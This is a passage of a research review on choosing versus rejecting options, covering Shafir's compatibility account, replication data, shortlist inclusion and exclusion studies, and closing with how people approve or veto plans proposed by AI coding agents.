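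Much of the relevant evidence remains unpublished. Shafir and Cheek refer to a manuscript, *Further exploring choosing versus rejecting*, that contains the failed rerun from 2021, an updated vacation problem and several new problems. Shafir had mentioned an earlier version in 2018, and in 2025 the replicators were still asking for the materials and data. The FORRT atlas lists three replications of *Choosing versus rejecting*, two as failed and Shafir and Cheek's as mixed, and none is later than 2024. The custody problem is therefore the only one of the eight with published data showing that updating the features brings the effect back.

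## Where the explanations disagree and what the data say

Most experiments on choosing and rejecting cannot distinguish between the explanations, because they pair an attractive enriched option with a less attractive plain one. Ganzach makes this point about Shafir's problems. If people like the enriched option better, it should do better in the choose frame under all three explanations, so a sum of shares above 100 favors none of them.

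Ganzach also concludes that no experiment built on Shafir's design supports compatibility over accentuation. The only study in the review that does, by Ganzach and Schul, asked people for judgments rather than choices. But the review leaves out Shafir and Cheek's two rewritten custody problems, which had appeared two months before Ganzach submitted it.

The accounts make different predictions about enriched options that most people dislike and about double majorities. They also differ on whether a single error rate could explain the results across many problems. The published percentages are enough to check all three points, although the papers don't report the calculations below.

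### When most people dislike the enriched option

If compatibility is right, the percentages of people choosing and rejecting an unpopular enriched option should add up to at least 100. Under accentuation or noisy rejection, the sum should be below 100. Among Shafir's seven two-option problems, only the one about political candidates has a clearly unpopular enriched option. The sum for that option was 113 in Shafir's 1993 study, but 80 when Chandrashekar and colleagues reran the problem in 2021.

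Small sample sizes don't explain either figure. The 95% interval for the 1993 sum is about 106 to 120, assuming half of the 398 participants were in each frame. For the rerun, it is about 76 to 85. Something about the participants, the procedure or the meaning of the descriptions must have changed.

In the 1993 figure, 21% of people chose this unpopular candidate when asked to choose, but only 8% kept him when asked to reject. This result is the exception to Ganzach's claim that accentuation explains all of the original results as well as compatibility does.

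Mistakes in rejecting can't explain that gap either. Mistakes alone would produce the 1993 percentages only if 8% of people really wanted him, rejecters made no errors and about 15% of choosers voted for the wrong person. In Chen's practice question, however, rejecters made most of the mistakes.

The 2021 figure is equally hard to explain by compatibility. Giving drawbacks more weight in the reject frame could only have lowered the candidate's keep share, but it was 20 points higher than his choose share.

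The vacation problem is a weaker test of the same kind. By 2021, the windy beach had become slightly less popular than the average one, and its sum was 96. Accentuation and noisy rejection both predict a sum below 100 for such an option, but the 95% interval runs from about 90 to 102, so compatibility could still be right. Chen's least attractive enriched options also had sums below 100 on average. The 1993 candidate is therefore the only clear case of an unpopular enriched option with a sum above 100.

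### When most people both choose and reject it

In the first of Shafir and Cheek's new custody problems, 71% of people awarded custody to the enriched parent and 57% denied it to the same parent. The 57% majority is unlikely to be due to chance (*z* is about 2.3). The two majorities together favor compatibility, because neither magnified differences nor occasional mistakes should make most people reject the parent that most people choose. The sum of the two percentages, 128, does not by itself favor compatibility, because the enriched parent was more popular overall.

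The error formula shows how many mistakes it would take to produce this result. With *c* for the choose share and *r* for the reject share, both written as fractions, the required share of rejecters who answer the wrong question is

*e* = (*c* + *r* − 1) / (2*c* − 1) = (0.71 + 0.57 − 1) / (1.42 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.42 = 0.67.

For this mistake to explain the whole effect, two thirds of the rejecters would have had to name the parent they wanted to keep. In Chen's online samples, 13% made the mistake on the practice question, and Shafir and Cheek had already excluded people who failed an attention check. An error rate of 24%, which fits the 2021 replication best, would have produced a reject share of 39%. The choose and reject shares would then have added up to 110, leaving 18 of the 28 points above 100 unexplained.

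The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to make a mistake, so the noise account could still fit the data if some people make more mistakes than others. If 71% of people prefer the enriched parent and only they make mistakes when rejecting, an error rate of 39% among them would reduce the keep share to 43%. Perhaps people who favor a parent with serious faults are less sure of their preference. But this version of the noise account is hard to distinguish from compatibility, since in both, the reject question makes people who favor the enriched option unusually likely to give it up.

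Some people may instead name whichever parent stands out, regardless of the question. If 28% of people did this and the rest answered consistently, the enriched parent's sum would be 128. Compatibility offers a reason why the same parent would stand out under both questions, but the percentages can't show whether people used that reason. Testing that requires evidence about what they were paying attention to.

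### One error rate for all the problems

If wrong answers cause the gap between the frames, the same group of people should give them at a similar rate from one problem to the next. Solving the formula for each problem gives the rate needed to produce the gap. If that rate is negative, which is impossible, wrong answers cannot explain the result.

The compatibility account can be tested in a similar way. If every enriched option gets the same boost in the choose frame, the logistic model multiplies the odds in its favor by the same number in every problem. In the original custody problem, those odds were 64 to 36 in the choose frame and 45 to 55 in the reject frame, so they were 2.2 times as high in the choose frame.

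| Problem | Error rate needed, 1993 | Error rate needed, 2021 | Odds multiplied by, 1993 | Odds multiplied by, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 0.68 | 0.21 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Vacation | 0.44 | 0.38 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Courses | 0.20 | −0.54 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| First pair of lotteries | 0.50 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Second pair of lotteries | 0.31 | 0.26 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Ice cream | 0.39 | 0.26 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
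| Candidates | −0.22 | 0.24 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

In the 2021 data, five of the seven problems need an error rate between 0.21 and 0.26. The evidence that the rates agree comes mainly from the two lottery pairs and the candidates, whose 95% intervals are about 0.13 to 0.28, 0.20 to 0.33 and 0.19 to 0.29. Opinion on custody and ice cream was so evenly divided that almost any error rate would fit. The vacation problem's estimate of 0.38 is equally imprecise and is compatible with the others.

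The course problem does not fit a 24% error rate. At that rate, about 48% of rejecters should have named the enriched course, but only 41% did, a difference of nearly three standard errors. With no errors, the result would be within the range of chance. The reject question there asked which course to postpone, which is milder than giving something up and may have been harder to misread.

The 1993 data show the opposite pattern. No single error rate comes close to fitting all seven problems, and the candidates problem would need a negative rate. But the odds multipliers all lie between 1.6 and 3.1, and a constant multiplier of about 2.2 would fit every problem to within sampling error. In the 2021 data, the multipliers range from 0.2 to 2.9, so a constant multiplier cannot fit them.

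The original results fit the compatibility explanation, while the replication results fit wrong answers or accentuation. The 2021 study has a larger sample and was preregistered, and the 1993 study may have included only problems that showed the effect. But both patterns could be real if people's feelings about the features had changed and the online workers made more mistakes than the original students.

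Wrong answers also explain one of the original results surprisingly well. Of the people who both chose and rejected the same lottery when Shafir asked them both questions, 74% named the enriched one. Errors that are equally common under both questions could not produce that imbalance, but suppose people make errors only when rejecting. Let *p* be the share who prefer the enriched lottery. The share who name it twice is then *pe*, because they choose correctly and reject wrongly. The share who name the plain lottery twice is (1 − *p*)*e*, so the inconsistent answers divide in the ratio

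*p* : (1 − *p*).

In the separate groups, 75% of people chose the enriched lottery in one pair and 77% in the other, so the expected split is about 76 to 24. The observed split was 74 to 26. The error rate would have to be 22%, the share of people who gave inconsistent answers. This rate is close to the 24% that fits the 2021 data.

The match could be partly luck, since only about 55 people gave inconsistent answers and the 95% interval for the 74% runs from about 62% to 86%. A 22% error rate also doesn't fully explain the results from separate groups. It would give the enriched lotteries a sum of about 111, but the original sums were 125 and 117. Chance could explain the 117, but less easily the 125. People who answer both questions may remember their first answer and try to be consistent, which would hide some of the effect of compatibility.

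### What people look at

If compatibility is right, the question should change what people pay attention to. *Attentional Selection Mediates Framing and Risk-Bias Effects* reports an experiment that used a divided-attention task based on the dot probe, a method in which people respond faster to a dot next to one of two items if they are already attending to that place. Participants compared two sequences of payoffs, and their attention went to the values that fitted the goal of the task. The strength of this tendency also predicted how they felt about risk.

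*Selective Integration*, by Usher, Tsetsos and colleagues, reviews the theory behind the experiment, according to which people take in a little information at a time and favor whatever fits their goal. This could lead them to give conflicting answers when choosing and when rejecting. Suppose, for example, that one option pays 80 and then 20, while the other pays 50 both times. People compare the payoffs one pair at a time and halve the value that doesn't fit the question.

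| | Variable option (80, 20) | Steady option (50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing (lower value in each pair counts half)** | 80 + 10 = 90 | 25 + 50 = 75 |
| **Rejecting (higher value in each pair counts half)** | 40 + 20 = 60 | 50 + 25 = 75 |

The variable option wins by 90 to 75 when people choose and loses by 60 to 75 when they reject, although both options pay 100 in total. Accentuation could not produce this reversal, because the options do not differ in total value and so leave it nothing to magnify. The dot-probe result therefore supports the mechanism that the compatibility explanation depends on. But a stream of numbers is much simpler than a description of a parent, and people reading a description can go back to a feature they have neglected.

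Eye-tracking experiments also show that the question affects attention. In *Two systems drive attention to rewards*, Kovach, Sutterer and colleagues (2014) asked people to pick either the item they preferred, to keep, or the one they liked less, to discard. People's eyes moved toward the item they eventually picked. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, people named the item they liked more or the one they disliked more. The experiment tested whether people always look more at valuable items or look more at whichever item fits the question. As the title indicates, the question mattered more than the items' value.

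Yoon and Venkatraman measured the size of this effect with consumer goods. They had 78 students rate 80 products and then decide between pairs with similar ratings. The analysis used only pairs with identical ratings. Students asked which product they liked more spent 38% of the decision time looking at the one they preferred and 32% looking at the other. Those asked which they disliked more spent 33% of the time on the product they rejected and 30% on the one they kept. Both groups looked longer at the product they were about to name, but the difference was twice as large for students asked which they liked more.

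Yoon and Venkatraman think this gaze pattern fits compatibility better than its rivals. They argue that if choosing makes people more committed, as Wedell proposed, choosers should consider both products more thoroughly, so their attention should be less selective. That inference is debatable, because in Wedell's account choosing widens the perceived difference between options, and looking longer at the preferred one could be how this happens. The direction of the students' gaze supports compatibility, but their more selective gaze when choosing also fits accentuation and noisy rejection.

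These studies all recorded attention to whole options or single payoffs, whereas Shafir's account is about features. Chen's eye-tracking experiment did record attention to features, but it did not show the pattern Shafir's account predicts. People may also look at an option because they have nearly decided to choose or reject it, in which case their gaze would reflect the decision more than cause it.

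### Double majorities without an enriched option

Laran and Wilcox found much larger reversals than Shafir did, using problems that did not compare an enriched option with a plain one. In their first study, 163 students decided between two apartments. One cost $850 a month and was far from nightlife, and the other cost $940 and was close to it. When asked which to choose, 75.6% chose the $940 apartment, but when asked which to reject, 69.4% rejected it.

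Some of the students had first unscrambled sentences containing words such as "bargain" and "frugal". In this group, most choosers chose the cheap apartment and most rejecters rejected it. The descriptions had not changed, so a fixed list of advantages and drawbacks cannot explain why this pattern shifted from the other apartment to the cheap one.

Laran and Wilcox propose that choosers think mostly about the option that fits their existing preference, while rejecters think mostly about the other option and keep it if its features appeal to them. The table shows the results for the option that fitted the students' initial preference.

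| Condition | Choose share | Keep share | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment near nightlife | 75.6% | 30.6% | 145 |
| Cheaper apartment, after words about saving | 63.9% | 36.0% | 128 |
| Basic iPad, against $300 | 64.0% | 36.4% | 128 |
| Better iPad, against $300 | 89.7% | 31.6% | 158 |
| Basic iPad, against $350 | 61.1% | 12.1% | 149 |
| Apartment near nightlife, neither has a pool | 38.3% | 73.0% | 65 |
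| Apartment near nightlife, while remembering 4 digits | 68.4% | 40.0% | 128 |
| Apartment near nightlife, while remembering 9 digits | 52.8% | 68.9% | 84 |

In the iPad study, one of the 240 students would receive the prize. Offering a better iPad made choosers more likely to take it, but not rejecters. Offering more money made rejecters less likely to keep the iPad but hardly affected choosers. One would expect this if each group mostly considered only one of the prizes.

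Students in the first study also listed the features they had considered. Choosers listed more positive features than rejecters (6.4 against 5.0) and fewer negative ones (0.9 against 1.9). These counts support the compatibility explanation more directly than the decisions do. But choosers also listed more features related to their initial preference, while rejecters listed more related to the alternative. In a statistical analysis, this difference could account for the reversal.

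Accentuation cannot explain these double majorities, and mistaken answers explain them poorly. In some conditions, almost equal shares of people chose and rejected the favorite (63.9% and 64.0% in one, 64.0% and 63.6% in another), as would happen if nearly every rejecter had answered the wrong question. Laran and Wilcox rule out mistakes because only two students in the iPad study changed their answers when given the chance 45 minutes later, but someone who misreads a question once may misread it again. The $350 condition is better evidence against mistakes. Even if every rejecter had answered the wrong question, 39% would have appeared to keep the iPad, but only 12% did.

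The memory results also contradict the idea that rejecting is noisy because it uses up mental capacity. If it were, giving rejecters nine digits to remember should have pushed their answers toward 50:50. Instead, the share who kept that apartment rose from 40% to 69%, about the same as the share who normally chose it. Laran and Wilcox tentatively suggest that people fall back on their initial preference when a task becomes too difficult.

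These effects are far larger than most others in research on choosing and rejecting, and they are hard to reconcile with Chen's results. If people generally think about the less preferred option when rejecting and then often keep it, popular options should have had large sums in Chen's experiments and in the 2021 replication, but the replication's most popular lottery had a sum of only 119. An independent repetition of the apartment and iPad studies would therefore be valuable.

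### Confidence without a change in preference

The match between a question and the options can also affect how people feel about a decision without changing what they decide. In *Rejecting a Bad Option Feels Like Choosing a Good One*, Perfecto, Galak and colleagues (2017) showed people 16 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman they would choose, or reject, as a model for an advertising campaign. Both faces had been rated attractive in half of the pairs and unattractive in the other half. Participants rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 9, and 1,501 remained after the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check.

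| | Confidence when choosing | Confidence when rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Two attractive faces | 7.04 | 6.33 |
| Two unattractive faces | 6.05 | 6.45 |

People were more confident when they chose one of two attractive faces or rejected one of two unattractive ones, and they expected more people to agree with them. The same pattern appeared with pairs of words such as "joy" and "kiss" or "poison" and "slaughter", and it was stronger for extreme words than for mild ones. Whether people were asked to choose or reject did not change which word they preferred.

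Meloy and Russo had reported a similar match between task and options in 2004, but Perfecto and colleagues consider their confidence results inconsistent. In one of Meloy and Russo's experiments, people deciding between two bad employees were about equally confident whether they were choosing or rejecting, and in another the pattern did not appear. Perfecto and colleagues also point out that the supposedly good employees had some bad features and the bad ones had some good features, a problem that Perfecto and colleagues' own materials avoided.

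In a further study with 361 people, choosing between good words felt easier than rejecting one (average ratings of 5.7 and 4.3 on a nine-point scale), but with bad words, rejecting felt easier than choosing (5.7 and 4.4). This counts against the claim that rejecting is simply the harder task. However, people took longer to reject than to choose even when the words were bad (7.6 seconds against 6.6). That difference could be due to chance.

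Perfecto and colleagues think people mistake the ease of a matched decision for confidence in their preference. To test this, they warned some participants that the phrasing of the question could affect how easy the decision seemed. With good words, unwarned participants were much more confident when choosing than when rejecting (7.43 against 5.99), but the gap almost disappeared among those who saw the warning (7.11 against 7.04). With bad words, the warning reversed the gap, which the researchers had not predicted. The warning cannot have removed a real difference in how hard the decisions were, so at least part of the effect on confidence came from how people interpreted the feeling of ease.

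This research supports the general principle of compatibility but not Shafir's claim about preferences. A match can make a decision feel easier without changing the outcome. But the paired words had similar ratings, and neither had a mix of strong advantages and drawbacks, so the question was unlikely to change people's preferences in these studies.

### The missing experiment

Ganzach calls for a preregistered experiment in which the plain options are more attractive than the enriched ones. Ganzach's 1995 study had options of this kind, but it was not designed to compare compatibility with accentuation. The candidate problem also has such options, but it is only one problem, and its two published results contradict each other.

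An experiment with only unattractive enriched options could still be hard to interpret. If compatibility and accentuation both operate, they would push the sum in opposite directions, so a result near 100 could mean that they cancelled out or that neither had any effect. Including pairs in which the enriched and plain options are equally attractive would help. In those pairs, accentuation has no difference to magnify, and wrong answers move as many people one way as the other. Both accounts therefore predict a sum of 100, however strong the process is, and only compatibility predicts a higher one.

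The experiment could also include Ganzach's other proposal, pairs that differ only in attractiveness. Adding Chen's question about a certain win and a certain loss would help distinguish accentuation from noisy rejection, because almost everyone should be sure which is better.

| Pair of options | Sum for | Compatibility | Accentuation | Noisy rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched option is less attractive | Enriched option | Above 100 | Below 100 | Below 100 |
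| Both equally attractive | Enriched option | Above 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two plain options, one better | Better option | About 100 | Above 100 | Above 100 |
| Certain win and certain loss | Certain win | About 100 | About 100 | Above 100 |

Researchers would need a separate group of people to rate the options' attractiveness beforehand, so that the decisions could not influence the ratings. They would also need many problems, since the peculiarities of one description can easily outweigh the effect of the question. Testing pairs of bad options would show whether rejecting is always noisier than choosing or only when it doesn't match the options, as the work on confidence suggests.

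Such an experiment would need about 525 people in each frame, roughly as many as in the 2021 replication, to have a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between the frames in a single evenly balanced problem.

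## What happens with more than two options

With two options, rejecting one selects the other. With three or more, people use "veto" for procedures that can leave different numbers of options.

| Procedure | What the person does | What can be left |
|---|---|---|
| Forced rejection | Compares all the options and strikes them out until one remains | Exactly one option |
| Free strike-out | Compares all the options and removes any that seem unacceptable | Several, one or none |
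| Yes-or-no verdict | Judges each option alone | Several, one or none |

Only forced rejection is the logical reverse of picking a single winner. The reverse of striking out any number of options is marking every option worth keeping, and the reverse of vetoing one option is approving it.

### Striking out all but one

In Shafir's eighth problem from 1993, 139 participants saw three lotteries, one of them enriched, and either chose one or had to reject two. In the choose frame, 61% took the enriched lottery. In the reject frame, 56% gave it up, so 44% kept it, which is 17 points lower. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 1 to 33 points. Chandrashekar and colleagues reran the problem and found a smaller gap in the same direction when rejections are counted per person.

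With three options, a majority against an option doesn't mean that it loses, even though these percentages look like a double majority. If the other two lotteries split the remaining 56% of the keep decisions equally, each had 28%, and the enriched lottery won in both frames.

Mistakes can also produce such a result more easily than they can with two options. Someone who reads "reject two" as "choose two" will name their two favorites. If everyone ranked the enriched lottery first or second, only 28% of rejecters would have had to misread the task to turn a true reject share of 39% into 56%:

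0.72 × 39 + 0.28 × 100 = 56.

With three lotteries, a person who rejects two at random keeps the enriched one a third of the time, so guessing pulls its keep share toward 33%, rather than toward 50% as it does with two options. About 61% of rejecters would have had to guess to lower the share from 61% to 44%, so guessing alone is an unlikely explanation.

With more than two options, people can also reject in different ways. To reduce six options to one, a person can remove the worst, then the worst of those left, and so on for five rounds. If each round carried a 5% risk of removing the favorite by mistake, the favorite would survive all five only 77% of the time. The person can instead find the best option and cross out the rest, which takes much less work and turns the rejection into an ordinary choice. On the compatibility account, people who remove options one by one would look for drawbacks,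 while those who pick out the best would look for advantages.

Shafir's study with six lotteries gives evidence about which method people use. Four groups of about 60 people were each given a different task: choose one lottery, reject one, choose five or reject five. Each group's answers give a ranking from most to least favored. Rejecting five produced the same ranking as choosing one, a rank correlation of 1.0. The rankings from choosing five and rejecting one had a correlation of 0.89. Groups given the same verb, "choose" or "reject", agreed much less, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.09.

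People seem to convert a long task into the shorter one with the same result, so that with six options they choose one when told to reject five, and reject one when told to choose five. If so, the number of options to be left matters more than whether people are told to choose or reject, and a reviewer who has to strike out five of six may look for advantages, as people do when choosing.

The correlations are consistent with this inference, but people with fixed preferences would produce the same pattern without converting anything. Choosing one and rejecting five both identify a person's favorite option, and rejecting one and choosing five both identify their least favorite. A risky lottery that 30% of people like best and 40% like least would rank near the top on the first measure and at the bottom on the second. So low correlations between groups given the same verb are not evidence of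 inconsistency.

A rank correlation can also miss a large difference between the frames. Suppose choosers picked the six lotteries 40, 20, 15, 10, 8 and 7% of the time, and rejecters were left with them 25, 21, 18, 14, 12 and 10% of the time. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1.0, but the most popular lottery's share is 15 points lower among rejecters, a gap about as large as the one in the three-lottery problem.

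With only six items, the correlations are coarse as well. For rankings without ties, the formula is

correlation = 1 − Σ*d*²/35,

where *d* is the difference between a lottery's two ranks. The 0.89 means that two pairs of neighboring lotteries had swapped places. Two unrelated rankings would reach 0.43 or more about one time in five, so that figure can't establish whether the groups agreed a little or not at all. And 60 people spread over six lotteries give an average of 10 answers each, so a few people changing their minds could reorder the middle of a ranking. A record of how people worked through the list would be better evidence of conversion than the rankings are.

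### Shortlists by inclusion and exclusion

People who face many options often make a shortlist before deciding. They can do this by inclusion, marking any options they want to consider further, or by exclusion, removing any they don't. The two methods would give the same list if people excluded exactly the options they would not include.

An early study of hiring, *Decision bias and personnel selection strategies* (Huber, Neale and Northcraft, 1987), found that people who rejected unsuitable job applicants left more of them to be interviewed than people who accepted suitable ones. Accepting also took longer, particularly when the costs were made prominent, which counts against the idea that rejecting is always more work.

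Yaniv and Schul (1997), in *Elimination and inclusion procedures in judgment*, found the same difference when people narrowed down possible answers to a question. Lists made by elimination were longer and more often included the right answer. Length alone would produce some of this gain, since a random half of the possible answers is more likely to include the right one than a random fifth.

In a more recent experiment, Lee and Park (2019), in *The Effect of Inclusion versus Exclusion on Consideration Set Size*, asked 147 online workers to imagine planning a family trip to Hawaii and showed them 12 hotels that differed in price, room size, beach access, view and other features. Those randomly assigned to include hotels kept 3.20 on average, and those assigned to exclude hotels kept 6.82. The gap was slightly larger in an earlier experiment, in which 124 people picked the method themselves.

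Such comparisons are harder to interpret when people pick the method themselves, because different people prefer different methods. Lee and Park found that indecisive people were less likely to pick inclusion. They also kept more hotels than decisive people did when assigned to exclusion (8.06 against 5.56), while the difference was small under inclusion (3.50 against 2.88). People's preferences also depend on the task. In one study reported in *Liberal-conservative differences in inclusion-exclusion strategy choice* (Jasper and Ansted, 2008), 81% of people preferred inclusion for deciding whom to hire, while 61% preferred exclusion for deciding whom to fire.

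Jasper and Ansted's own experiment is an exception to the usual result. They gave 76 students descriptions of 16 patients who needed an organ transplant and let the students pick a method for deciding whom to consider seriously. The average number of patients listed differed by only a quarter of a patient between methods.

| Experiment | Options | Kept by inclusion | Kept by exclusion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
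| Yaniv and Schul, first set of questions | 20 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 2.8 |
| Yaniv and Schul, second set of questions | 20 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| Lee and Park, method picked by participant | 12 | 3.42 | 7.61 | 2.2 |
| Lee and Park, method assigned | 12 | 3.20 | 6.82 | 2.1 |
| Jasper and Ansted, method picked by participant | 16 | 8.15 | 8.40 | 1.0 |

One likely reason for the small difference is that the students had a target. Half read that about 3 to 5 organs were available, and their lists averaged 6.49 patients. The other half read that there were 14 to 16, and their lists averaged 10.35. The number of organs therefore made far more difference than the method. If people know roughly how many options should be left, they can stop at about the same point whichever way they work. But the students were not randomly assigned to a method, so the comparison between methods is weaker evidence than Lee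 and Park's second experiment.

In a forced task, the sums of shares for all the options always average 100, but the sum has to be read differently here. In the hotel experiment with assigned methods, 27% of people included the average hotel and 43% excluded it, for a sum of 70. The missing 30 points represent hotels that people had no strong wish to include or exclude.

Yaniv and Schul explain this with two criteria. Under inclusion, an option has to be good enough to add. Under exclusion, it only has to be good enough not to remove, which is a lower standard. Suppose someone scores six options 9, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 2. Including those that score at least 7 gives a list of two, while excluding those below 4 gives a list of five. The options scored 6, 5 and 4 are on the list only under exclusion.

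In *Acceptance and Elimination Procedures in Choice* (2000), Yaniv and Schul trace the two criteria to different starting points. People who include options start with an empty list and people who exclude them start with a full one, so in both cases an option stays where it began unless they act. Yaniv and Schul tested the idea with realistic career decisions, using alternatives whose strength they had measured beforehand. As they predicted, the two methods differed most on middling alternatives. Buyers also tend to stay close to the starting point. Lee and Park cite research in which customers paid more when they removed extras from a product than when they added them.

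Yoon and Venkatraman count the result for middling alternatives as support for compatibility, since such alternatives offer weak reasons both to accept and to eliminate them. This describes plain options well, but an enriched option can also be middling overall if its advantages and drawbacks roughly cancel out, and it offers strong reasons both to accept and to eliminate it. Measuring only an alternative's overall strength doesn't separate the two cases. The two-criterion model can also account for longer lists under exclusion without any change in how people weigh advantages and drawbacks, so longer lists alone are not evidence for compatibility.

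Knowledge seems to reduce the difference. Yaniv, Schul and colleagues (2002), in *Inclusive and exclusive modes of thinking*, found larger discrepancies between inclusion and exclusion among people who knew less about the subject. This makes sense if people are unsure about most of the options between the two bars, because those who know more will be unsure about fewer options.

### Whether the final pick changes

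A longer shortlist does not necessarily change the winner. In the example with six scores, the option with a 9 is on both lists. If the same person then picks the best option from either list, the result is the same, and the longer list only takes longer to review.

In *Choosing versus rejecting options at different stages of decision making*, Levin, Jasper and Forbes (1998) had people narrow a long list to a single option in three stages. One experiment used 24 cars and the other 32 graduate schools. Some participants recorded which options they would include at each stage, and others recorded which they would exclude. Those who excluded kept significantly more options after the first and second stages, whether or not some information about the options was missing. But Levin and colleagues found no systematic difference in the final choices. They conclude that when excluding, people keep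 the options they are unsure about, and when including, they drop them.

This is the most direct evidence that the verb affects the shortlist more than the winner, and it fits the idea that people end a long rejection task by looking for the one they want. The winner might still change in some cases. When final choices are spread over 24 or 32 options, most options get few votes, so a moderate shift is hard to detect. A comparison of the whole distribution could also miss a shift confined to a few enriched options.

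The two lists would overlap less neatly if the question changed the weights as well as the bar. In the earlier example of an enriched and a plain option, the scores are 6 and 2.5 when drawbacks weigh little, so an inclusion bar of 3 lets in only the enriched option. When drawbacks weigh more, the scores are −6 and −2, so an exclusion bar of −4 leaves only the plain option. The lists then have nothing in common, so the winner must differ. Checking whether options on people's inclusion lists are missing from their exclusion lists would therefore test compatibility better than comparing the lists' lengths.

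The winner can also change if someone else makes the final decision. Suppose an assistant draws up the list and a manager with different tastes picks from it. An option the assistant considers middling reaches the manager under exclusion but not under inclusion, and the manager may like it best. The same can happen if new information arrives between the two stages.

Exclusion may also produce shortlists that agree better with people's own stated priorities. *Choosing what I want or keeping what I should* reports this result from four studies in which people reduced a set of alternatives to several they would keep. The advantage was larger for people who knew less about the subject. One proposed reason is that inclusion makes people think about the good points of each alternative, so they start to favor some that they had originally rated low.

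On the simplest version of the noisy-rejection account, exclusion lists should match people's priorities less well than inclusion lists, but the studies found the reverse. The account could still hold for pairs, where a person who misreads the question names the wrong option. With a long list, someone who starts crossing out favorites has more chances to notice the mistake.

### One option at a time

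A yes-or-no decision removes the comparison with other options. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, use the term joint evaluation for judging options side by side and separate evaluation for judging each one alone. In their example, a home buyer first tours several houses on the market. If the buyer rejects them all, they must then accept or reject each new house as it comes up for sale, and they may end up with a different type of house from the one they would have chosen in a direct comparison.

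In one experiment, participants acted as the owner of a consulting firm looking to hire a programmer who used a special computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in the last two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Participants said how much salary they would pay.

| | Experienced candidate | Candidate with high grades |
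|---|---|---|
| Both candidates seen together | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Each candidate seen alone | $26,800 | $32,700 |

If the firm had hired anyone judged worth at least $30,000, both candidates would have passed on these averages when seen together, with the experienced one ahead. The experienced candidate would have failed when seen alone. So a manager who vetoes candidates one at a time could reject the person who would have won a direct comparison.

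Hsee and colleagues attribute the reversal to how easily people can evaluate a feature on its own. A grade average of 4.9 out of 5 is obviously high, but few people know whether 70 KY programs is a lot until they see a candidate with 10. Comparison therefore adds weight mainly to features that are hard to judge on their own.

In another study they review, by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, participants took the side of one homeowner in a dispute with a neighbor. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbor $800, and another gave each of them $500. When they compared the two, 75% found the first more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable. The response changed from a comparison to a rating along with the presentation, so either change could have contributed. The programmer experiment avoids this problem because everyone answered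 in dollars.

Separate verdicts also depend heavily on where people think "good" begins. Hsee and colleagues illustrate this with two business school applicants who scored 610 and 590 on the admission test. An evaluator who knows only that the average is 500 will consider both scores good. One who knows only that the average is 600 will consider the first good and the second bad, although they differ by just 20 points. In practice people blur such boundaries, since they can guess that 601 is hardly better than 600. But a yes-or-no verdict requires a cutoff, which can separate two nearly equal options while treating two very different ones alike.

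The order of the options can also matter, because people who judge a series remember the earlier options and compare new ones with them. Hsee and colleagues therefore regard joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum. People judge the first option in a series almost on its own, and the sixth more by comparison with the earlier ones.

The verb can also affect how people judge a single option. Yaniv, Schul and colleagues relate their findings to the allow-forbid effect in opinion surveys, in which some people who would not "allow" something would not "forbid" it either. Under the two-criterion model, a middling option is not good enough to approve but not bad enough to veto. It is therefore rejected if it needs approval and accepted if it goes ahead unless vetoed, even though the person's opinion of it is the same.

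Hsee and colleagues distinguish how people respond to options (by accepting or rejecting) from how they evaluate them (jointly or separately). An experiment can easily change both at once. Suppose one group sees six plans together and picks the best, while another sees them one at a time and vetoes any it objects to. The groups differ in whether they choose or reject, how many plans they may leave, and whether they can compare plans, so any of these three differences could explain a difference in the winning plan. To isolate the effect of choosing versus rejecting, the second group would have to see all six plans together and reject exactly five.

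## Approve one or veto the rest: people reviewing AI plans

Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software, already often propose a plan and wait for the user to accept it. In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler suggests organizing larger projects in a similar way. Several AI models would propose different plans for a goal, independent evaluators would help compare them, and other systems would carry out the one selected. The plans would be written documents that people could interpret, at least to some extent. Someone asked to approve one of two such plans, or to veto one, is in the same logical position as a juror in the custody problem.

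### One plan at a time

Current tools mostly show the user a single plan. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes the "plan modes" of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agent reads the existing code and drafts a plan that lists which files it will change and how, and the user can ask for revisions before it starts. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that operates a web browser, similarly lets the user accept its plan, edit it or ask for a new one (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025).

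Magentic-UI also requires permission for some actions while it works. Its developers label each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. The user has to approve or disapprove actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, while actions that are never irreversible, such as scrolling, go ahead automatically. For actions that are sometimes irreversible, another AI model determines whether approval is needed.

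When there is only one plan, "approve" and "veto" differ mainly in what happens if the user does nothing. In Waypoint, a tool that Felder and colleagues built, the user must explicitly accept the plan as a whole, but each assumption in it stands unless the user rejects it. The designers let assumptions stand by default to spare users a long series of confirmations that they might click through without reading.

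The choice of default could matter a great deal for a plan with many steps. Suppose a middling step passes 85% of the time when it needs approval and 95% of the time when it goes ahead unless vetoed. If the decisions are independent, a plan with ten such steps would pass with no steps rejected 20% of the time under the first rule and 60% under the second. This gap could arise even if reviewers weigh advantages and drawbacks the same way under both rules. Testing whether the question changes how they weigh them requires giving reviewers at least two plans to compare.

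### A bold plan and a modest plan

Suppose a company wants its online store to load faster, and two AI systems propose plans. The bold plan moves the whole store to a new database over a weekend. It would cut loading times by 70% and halve the running costs, but if the move fails, the store could lose a day of orders. The modest plan keeps ready-made copies of the most popular pages. It would cut loading times by 15%, with no savings and little risk. The company asks half of its engineers to approve one plan and the other half to veto one.

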